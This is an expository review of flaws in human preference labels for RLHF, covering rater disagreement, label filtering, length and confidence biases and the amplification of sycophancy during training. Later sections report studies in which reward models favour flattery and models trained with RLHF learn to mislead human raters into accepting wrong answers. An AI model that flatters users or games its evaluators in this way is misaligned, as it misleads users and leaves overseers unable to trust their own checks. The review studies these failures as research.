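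Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that they favoured one answer about as decisively when raters diverged as when they agreed. Training on every individual label did not fix this. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it.

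The alternative model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. The mean represents how much raters like the answer overall, and the variance represents how much they differ. The predictions for two answers together give a probability for every possible label, from a tie to a significant preference, and training fits these probabilities to the labels raters gave. Given one pair of answers from MultiPref on which raters strongly diverged and one on which they agreed, the new model would rank the first pair as more contested 61.5% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model would do so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The two models predicted raters' preferences about equally well, with accuracies of 66.4% and 66.3%.

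A developer could use such a model to find contested pairs without buying several labels for each, but the variance doesn't show why raters differ. On the grapefruit pair, the model would give B the higher mean because most raters chose it, and the informed 15% would look like people with unusual tastes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from disagreement by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and treating variation in the grades as genuine ambiguity. But a rater who sincerely and consistently prefers the wrong answer fits neither category.

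Training a model to ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous may lower its evaluation scores. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score replies to underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

### What happens when developers drop contested pairs

A simpler policy is to remove disputed pairs before training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 data. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

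They then dropped 10% of the pairs because even the three most similar scores were more than two points apart. They also dropped another 22% whose overall preference was zero, as happens with scores of −1, −1 and 1, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first steps and to 0.878 at the end. Much of this rise was inevitable, since the researchers had removed the labels that disagreed. The data were still useful, and a reward model trained on them led a ranking of more than 140 in October 2024.

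When most raters share an error, as with the grapefruit pair, the same filter makes a surviving label more likely to be wrong. Suppose 85% of raters give the pair a 2, in favour of B, and 15% give it a −2, in favour of A. With three raters, any split puts the scores four points apart, so the researchers drop the pair, which happens 38% of the time. All three raters choose B 61% of the time and A only 0.3% of the time. If the pair survives, its label has a 99.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 85% for a single vote.

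With five raters, at least three always give the same score, so the method always keeps the pair. It ignores the other two scores as outliers, even if they come from the only raters who know about the trial. The label is wrong 97% of the time.

The filter therefore makes sense for close calls about style, where losing a pair does little harm. For factual questions, it removes some of the pairs most worth investigating and keeps the mistakes that all the raters agree on. Wang and colleagues also collected a written justification for each preference, which a developer could read before deciding which pairs to drop. The developer would need to investigate a claim that a trial contradicts the answer, but not a complaint that the answer is too long.

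### Asking raters to explain and reconsider

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of separating mistakes from legitimate differences. For each of 500 items, four annotators decided whether a short text supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, reviewing everyone's, including their own, without names. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected every explanation they had written for it.

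One text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement paired with it said that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text gave no maximum price. A third saw a contradiction and a fourth saw support, but both rejected their own explanations in the second round.

At least one such error appeared in 37.6% of the items. After the researchers removed the errors, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels that the raters who chose them defended. The data therefore contained both mistakes and reasonable differences, and no one could have told them apart from the original votes alone.

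The same procedure could help with the grapefruit pair. A bare vote for A gives B's supporters no reason to change their minds, but a sentence about drug levels 24 hours after the last glass might give them one. They would have to take that sentence on trust or look up the trial, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators had all the evidence in front of them. The procedure is also slow. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of paid work per item in total. A developer would probably reserve it for pairs that raters had already disagreed on.

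### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether a rater has any preference to record in the first place. They draw on 1964 survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

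Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what the rater values, to stable preferences. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, fall in between. A confusing task can also produce ratings that reflect the task more than the rater.

The paper proposes four tests of a rater's consistency. A developer can show the rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's judgments on different items that concern the same value. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, none of these tests would reveal the difference as long as each rater applies their own meaning consistently.

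In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as products of the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are across the dataset.

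*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Its creators looked for prompts that divide opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied this dataset and found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They report that in simulated votes by five raters, filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

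The headline figure of 18.7% appears to combine two comparisons. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped prompts out of 150 (11.3%) when only the consistent raters vote, and another 11 when only the inconsistent raters vote. Together these make 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%.

The measure of consistency is also open to question. The researchers divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of a random selection of that rater's scores, rather than using repeated items. Someone who calls every prompt about child safety extremely harmful counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild cases from serious ones may not. Removing raters who make such distinctions could raise the average harm score even if those raters were right.

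The results show that verdicts on borderline prompts can depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps. Because these harm ratings have no gold label, we can't tell from the results whether the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

We can conclude even less about factual questions. One PRISM rater gave a score of 89, and later 15, to an accurate answer about whether people can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, but the question has a right answer whether or not the rater has a view. If such swings are random, extra labels will average them out. If inconsistent raters tend to accept wrong answers, just as they tended to be lenient about harm, removing them would make factual labels more accurate, but the study did not test this.

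### Whether reward models can judge the raters

Another way to find bad labels is to compare them with the choices of existing reward models. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does this with eight high-scoring models and Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On 7.1% of the pairs, no model agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7% only one to three did, which together make up over a quarter of the data. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37.1%.

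Some of the disputed labels were plainly wrong. In one case, a user had asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

Three people then judged 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, and this time they could call both answers good or both bad. The researchers examined the pairs where no model had supported the original label and the new majority also rejected it, and attributed 64% of them to mislabelling. The other causes were subjective questions, different criteria, different thresholds for a good answer, and pairs in which both answers were harmful or both were false or irrelevant. When both answers were bad, the original raters had to choose arbitrarily because they could not reject both.

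The human check suggests that the committee of eight reward models is good at finding labels worth rechecking. Its judgements are less suitable as gold labels, because reward models can learn the labelling errors in their preference data, and these eight have overlapping training data, so they don't provide eight independent checks.

Yeh and colleagues' cleaning method could also replace a correct label with a wrong one, because it automatically flips any label that matches no committee model's preference. Suppose a single rater labelled the grapefruit pair and chose A because they knew about the trial. If all eight models preferred B, the method would change the label to B.

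A model trained on the cleaned data reportedly won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. But GPT-4o judged those comparisons, so the evidence that AI models had improved the labels came from another AI model. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) explains that researchers resort to indirect tests because preference data have no ground truth to measure the cleaning against. For factual pairs, however, researchers could often check a sample of the flipped labels against outside evidence.

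### When more than one label is right

Perspectivists reject the assumption behind this cleaning, that each item has one correct label. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, based their case on experiments in which annotators read medical sentences and chose the relation each expressed between two terms. One sentence said that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed, so a majority vote would have made it seem more precise than it is.

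Disagreement also showed how clear a sentence was. Annotators all agreed that a sentence describing antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They split over a sentence that only implied this relation, which said that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Aroyo and Welty therefore record all the votes and give unclear sentences less weight in training. They found that stricter guidelines produced more agreement but not better labels, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in.

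The medical experts were no more accurate than the crowd (79% against 81%). The experts more often marked a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state.

The argument has gained support since. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research on data annotation, criticise treating human disagreement as technical noise. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, apply a similar argument to RLHF. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts, mostly about matters on which cultural or regional background might affect the verdict. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants accepted or rejected each answer. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each won a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most raters had accepted.

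This percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would still have accepted two or more answers on about 80% of the prompts. Their written reasons, some of which reflected coherent local or practical viewpoints, support the argument better.

Perspectivists have a good case for keeping the full range of votes on matters of taste, values and vague language. But Aroyo and Welty also claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", which their experiments do not support. Their annotators judged what a sentence expressed, not whether it was true. Their own criticism of the experts relies on this distinction, since the experts could know that a relation was true even when the sentence did not state it.

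Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* contrasts labels for emotions with guesses about the weight of an ox at a livestock competition. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and we know this was very accurate because the ox was weighed, at 1,198 pounds.

Some factual questions seem to have two right answers because they are ambiguous. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia formed. The developer should clarify the prompt to specify which event it means, so that only one date is correct.

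The grapefruit pair mixes matters of preference with a matter of fact. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether A's caution is worth the extra reading, and specialists can disagree about whether an occasional small glass is safe because the evidence is unsettled. But the amount of simvastatin in the volunteers' blood did not depend on anyone's opinion. If a developer preserved B's claim about the three-hour gap as a legitimate point of view, the model would learn something false about a drug.

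## What raters reward when they do not check

Raters can all make the same mistake without sharing a false belief. Someone who has never heard of the interaction between simvastatin and grapefruit juice has no opinion about leaving a three-hour gap between them, but still has to choose between Answer A and Answer B. Finding and reading the trial might take an hour. It takes a few seconds to notice that B is short, sounds certain and lets the user keep drinking juice. If most raters decide on that basis, they make the same error. They can notice length, headings, lists and citations just as quickly.

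### When a cue stops accompanying the truth

Judging by cues can work well. Suppose 80% of correct answers sound confident and only 40% of wrong ones do. If a pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and only one of them sounds confident, a rater who picks the confident answer will be right 86% of the time. If a new model states its mistakes more firmly, so that 90% of wrong answers sound confident, a rater who follows the same rule will be right 31% of the time.

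A cue to correctness stays useful only while it is hard to produce without knowing the answer. People who are often confidently wrong can lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to hedge. A language model can produce a firm tone, extra paragraphs or praise for the user whether or not its answer is right. A real source that supports the claim is harder to produce, but the rater has to open it to distinguish it from one that is fake or doesn't support the claim.

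Many raters apparently don't check whether citations support an answer's claims. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from users who compared answers by models with web search. Citations that supported an answer's claims raised its chance of winning about as much (a coefficient of 0.29) as irrelevant ones did (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, where users did prefer citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) adds that SciArena's human judges favoured fewer but more varied citations. Familiarity with the literature may explain why SciArena's users differed from Search Arena's, though the two platforms also attract different questions.

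### How an assertive tone hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments on how well raters' judgements reflect factual errors. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

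The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misreported information from the prompt lowered it much less, so an overall score can hide both.

These raters were paying attention. The researchers planted some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked the planted answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it affect how they judge each kind of error.

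In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters looked for errors in 1,500 texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures below leave out refusals.

| Tone requested | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers | Minimum share that raters missed |
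|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming every error raters marked was real. If some were false alarms, raters missed even more. Raters also ranked the three tones in reverse, finding the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. Asking for simpler or more complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors raters found.

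A third group rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because readers may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The cautious texts received the lowest quality ratings, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower quality by itself.

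The models had between 6 and 52 billion parameters and date from 2023, so their mistakes may differ from those of current systems. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis when they acted as the experts. Their 300 texts covered five kinds of instruction, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three texts and could be chance. Chance is a much harder way to explain the gap between raters and researchers, because the researchers found about eleven times as many errors in the assertive condition as the raters did.

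### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether human labels encourage sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval by agreeing with or flattering the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, the dataset that Yeh and colleagues later cleaned. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that the rater chose an answer.

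Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so the analysis doesn't account for errors that GPT-4 missed.

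Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly on 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "all rocks are solid". For each, a user stated the misconception, one answer agreed persuasively, and another explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers chose between the two answers and were told not to check facts elsewhere. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

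The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the flattering answer above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, so this experiment shows how well people detect a persuasive falsehood more than how much they enjoy flattery. The test was also severe, because the researchers told a model to write deceptively and then selected the best of 4,096 attempts for each misconception.

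Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judged the user's claim as well as the answers. They used an AI grader to measure how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap |
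|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Crowdworkers in the user's role | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed equally. Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic-HH and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like agreement.

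Raters did not always reject misplaced agreement, though. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. For factual claims with divided evidence, it was 9.8 points in Anthropic-HH and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even with sound labels, a reward model could learn to reward agreement with users who are right and then do the same for users who are wrong.

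### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, provides a large public record of how style affects votes. Its operators, LMSYS, score each AI model by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe adding the differences in style between the two answers to this fit, so that it can attribute part of a win to style. In the version that LMSYS (2024) published in August, controlling for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages changed the ranking.

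Length matters far more than the other features. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives length a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. At that value, if two otherwise equal answers differ by one unit on the length scale, the longer one has a 56% chance of winning. SciArena's analysis gives length a coefficient of 0.33 for Search Arena and 0.141 for its own users, which suggests that the bias depends partly on who votes.

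Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public leaderboard, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Such adjustments correct the ranking of models but don't change the individual votes. They also can't distinguish padding from useful explanation, and they don't reduce the credit a false answer of average length gets for winning.

Preference data may favour long or structured answers even if raters do not want length or structure for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular set of reward-model training data. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100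 pairs per feature. On average, their preferences correlated slightly negatively with the added feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's scores correlated positively with it (+0.36).

One plausible explanation is that structured answers in ordinary data are often better in other ways. Raters may choose them for their content while the reward model learns to reward the structure. The raters in this experiment also had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more careful than usual.

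Newer reward models still have these biases, though not always in the expected direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a widely used ranking. On school mathematics problems, an older model favoured long correct answers over short ones. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, favoured the short ones and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

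All five reward models favoured confidence. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question a model had otherwise judged correctly, the model favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that rewards favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts it tested, a bias that training can enlarge. These tests measure reward models rather than raters, so the labels may not be the only cause.

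### Matching pairs by length

A developer can stop length from influencing a label by showing raters pairs of similar length. For the grapefruit pair, this would mean padding B or cutting A. Cutting A could remove the explanation of why the juice is a problem, and B would still sound more certain.

Removing one cue may give the others more influence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty changed the reward rather than the labels, but having raters compare answers of equal length could have a similar effect if they rely on tone instead.

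Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to make reward models rely less on five features by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Across all five, the share of cases in which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured flattery less than people did. Developers therefore need to measure what raters prefer before deciding which way to correct a model.

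### Asking about correctness separately

A rater who suspects that B is wrong but finds it more useful has to combine the two judgements when asked a single question. Separate questions let the rater record both, so the developer can put correctness first. But a rater who hasn't noticed B's mistake will mark B as correct and useful.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this remedy with 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge. They prepared 12 answers to each question, about 50 or 100 words long, some correct and others with planted mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They converted raters' choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is more likely to win.

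When 377 crowdworkers chose the better answer, long answers with several major errors scored 1025 and short correct ones scored 970. With that gap, the wrong answer would be expected to win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When the researchers asked about accuracy separately, the crowd's scores were almost the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). A smaller group of annotators with master's degrees gave those two kinds of answer 1040 and 787, so it was possible to detect the errors.

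Hosking and colleagues did find one benefit in asking about errors. Raters who worked through the list of errors before giving an overall score let those errors affect the score more than raters who never saw the list did. Asking about errors separately can make raters give more weight to the errors they notice, but it doesn't make them find errors they would otherwise miss.

### More time and instructions to check

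Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Reading two 100-word answers in that time means reading 600 words a minute, far faster than most people can. The delay was too short to ensure that raters read both answers, let alone checked them.

Instructions to check facts can fail for the same reason. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but those raters still missed most of the errors in assertive texts. They earned £0.60 for each pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

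Neither study compared short deadlines with long ones, or raters told to check with raters who weren't, so they don't show how much longer deadlines or instructions to check could help if the pay were high enough. A developer could test this by paying for the extra time and asking raters to record which claims they looked up and where. If a rater earning £13 an hour spent an hour on the simvastatin trial, that one grapefruit label would cost more than twenty times what Hosking and colleagues paid for a pair.

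## What training does with the errors that remain

Because thorough checking is expensive, some wrong labels will reach the training data. The reward model may learn a pattern from them, and training may then push the language model towards answers that fit that pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses both steps mathematically for one kind of error, endorsing a user's false belief.

### How training reweights a model's answers

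Before RLHF, the base model already gives each possible answer some probability. In the ideal case, training multiplies that probability by a factor that depends on the answer's learned reward r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The number β measures optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes the model towards answers with a high learned reward. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point determines β, and a weaker penalty makes β larger. Real training algorithms only approximate this formula.

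Suppose a user says they leave three hours between grapefruit juice and simvastatin and believe this makes the combination safe. The base model endorses this belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. If 60% of raters prefer the endorsement, the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than the correction's. At a pressure of 1, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^0.405 = 1.5, from 0.25 to 0.375, so the model endorses the belief 27% of the time. At a pressure of 5, the multiplier is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the rate reaches 65%.

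If better labelling cuts the share of raters who prefer the endorsement from 60% to 45%, the multiplier at a pressure of 1 is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Because the multiplier is below 1, more pressure makes endorsements rarer, and at a pressure of 5 the rate falls to 8%.

| Raters who prefer the endorsement | Endorsement rate at pressure 1 | At pressure 5 | At pressure 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 98% | over 99.9% |
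| 60% | 27% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 93% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 14% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Better labels help most when they bring the rate at which raters favour a false belief below one half. Under heavy optimisation pressure, lowering that rate from 55% to 45% takes the model from endorsing the belief nearly every time to almost never endorsing it. Lowering it from 75% to 60% achieves almost nothing, even though it is a bigger change in the raters.

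Whether more than half of raters prefer the endorsement matters even more in best-of-N, in which a developer leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If endorsements always have a slightly higher reward than corrections, the user sees an endorsement whenever the N answers include one. With five answers, each with a 20% chance of being an endorsement, this happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The result is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred the endorsement, because the method uses only the ranking. If 49% preferred it, the user would see an endorsement only when all five answers were endorsements, or 0.03% of the time.

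### When a behaviour grows

The paper's first theorem covers any behaviour that an answer can show and any level of pressure:

change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Both the covariance and the average are calculated from the base model's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to have larger weights.

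This method gives the same result for the worked case. At a pressure of 1, endorsements have a weight of 1.5 and corrections a weight of 1, so the average weight is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by 1.1 gives an increase of 7.3 percentage points in the share of endorsements, from 20% to 27.3%.

The change also depends on how often the base model endorses the belief. If it never does, training has nothing to amplify. If it does so 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the endorsement, the rate rises to only 1.5% at a pressure of 1, but to 7% at a pressure of 5. An accurate base model therefore gives some protection against bad labels, but less as pressure increases.

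### Why a majority on average is not enough

So far, every endorsement has had the same reward. In practice some are more persuasive than others, and training can favour the persuasive ones.

Suppose 90% of endorsements are polished, and 60% of raters prefer one of these to a correction. The other 10% are clumsy, and only 2% of raters prefer them. Overall, raters choose the endorsement in 54% of comparisons. Yet the average endorsement has a slightly lower reward than a correction, because rewards follow the logarithm of the odds, and the clumsy endorsements' heavy losses outweigh the polished ones' narrow wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that this can happen, and that under very light pressure the average reward determines which way the model moves. In this example, endorsements would at first become slightly rarer. By a pressure of 1, however, the model would produce fewer clumsy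 endorsements but more polished ones, and endorsements' share of its responses would have risen from 20% to 25%.

A rare kind of answer can have a much larger effect. Suppose corrections always get a reward of 1, while 99% of endorsements get 0 and the other 1% get 3, perhaps because they cite an impressive study that doesn't exist. Raters would prefer the correction in more than 72% of comparisons. At a pressure of 1, training cuts the endorsement rate from 20% to 10%. At a pressure of 5, the rate rises to 98%, and nearly all of those endorsements are of the rare kind.

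A developer who tested this model after light training would conclude that the labels were working. The labels therefore need to favour the truth even for kinds of answer the base model rarely produces, which may hardly appear in the labelled data.

These calculations also assume that the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. If it can't, a small majority for endorsements may not give them a higher average reward. The paper derives a safety margin for the reward model's error. If all the relevant preference rates lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a uniform majority of about 56% guarantees a higher average reward for endorsements.

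### Tests on public reward models

The paper then tests how often real reward models favour endorsement. Its prompts come from a test set by Sharma and colleagues, in which users suggest an answer to a factual question or challenge the model's first reply by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

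Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers separated these prompts from those where correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different model. As N grew, the model sided with the user more often on the first group and less often on the second, as the theory predicts. The same model also agreed with the user more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

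The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more assertive style, and the reward models may have favoured that style. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### A penalty for agreement

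If the labels can't be fixed, a developer could correct the reward instead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty λ from every answer that endorses a false belief. It chooses the smallest penalty that stops training from making endorsements more common than they were in the base model:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of endorsements / average weight of corrections)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. In the worked case the penalty is 0.405, which equals the advantage the raters gave endorsements. The paper proves that this penalty changes the trained model the least of all the ways to prevent an increase, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from the other labels.

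The penalty only stops the problem from getting worse, so the model would still endorse the three-hour gap 20% of the time. It also requires the developer to know which users hold false beliefs, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. But a developer who already knows that a three-hour gap doesn't work could have corrected the label. The penalty is most useful when the developer can recognise a false belief but can't afford to relabel every comparison that involves it.

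The paper does not test the penalty, but it cites an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. A detector of agreement would also make mistakes, and training could exploit them, for example by teaching the model to endorse a belief through what it leaves out.

### An experiment in which raters became worse at finding errors

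The theory so far treats the raters as fixed. But if training makes a model more persuasive, the same raters may judge its new answers less accurately. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming.

The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset. Each was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers, one of them wrong but tempting. Three to five people with no time limit had established which was correct. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

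Wen and colleagues used three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this was meant to imitate them. It matched human verdicts better (a correlation of 0.59) than full correctness did (0.49).

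The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on tests of their own. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 for reading and up to $9 for programming.

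The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
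| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, their accuracy on the reading questions was about 52% before training and 50% after. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

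Lack of effort does not explain the increase in errors. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the new programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

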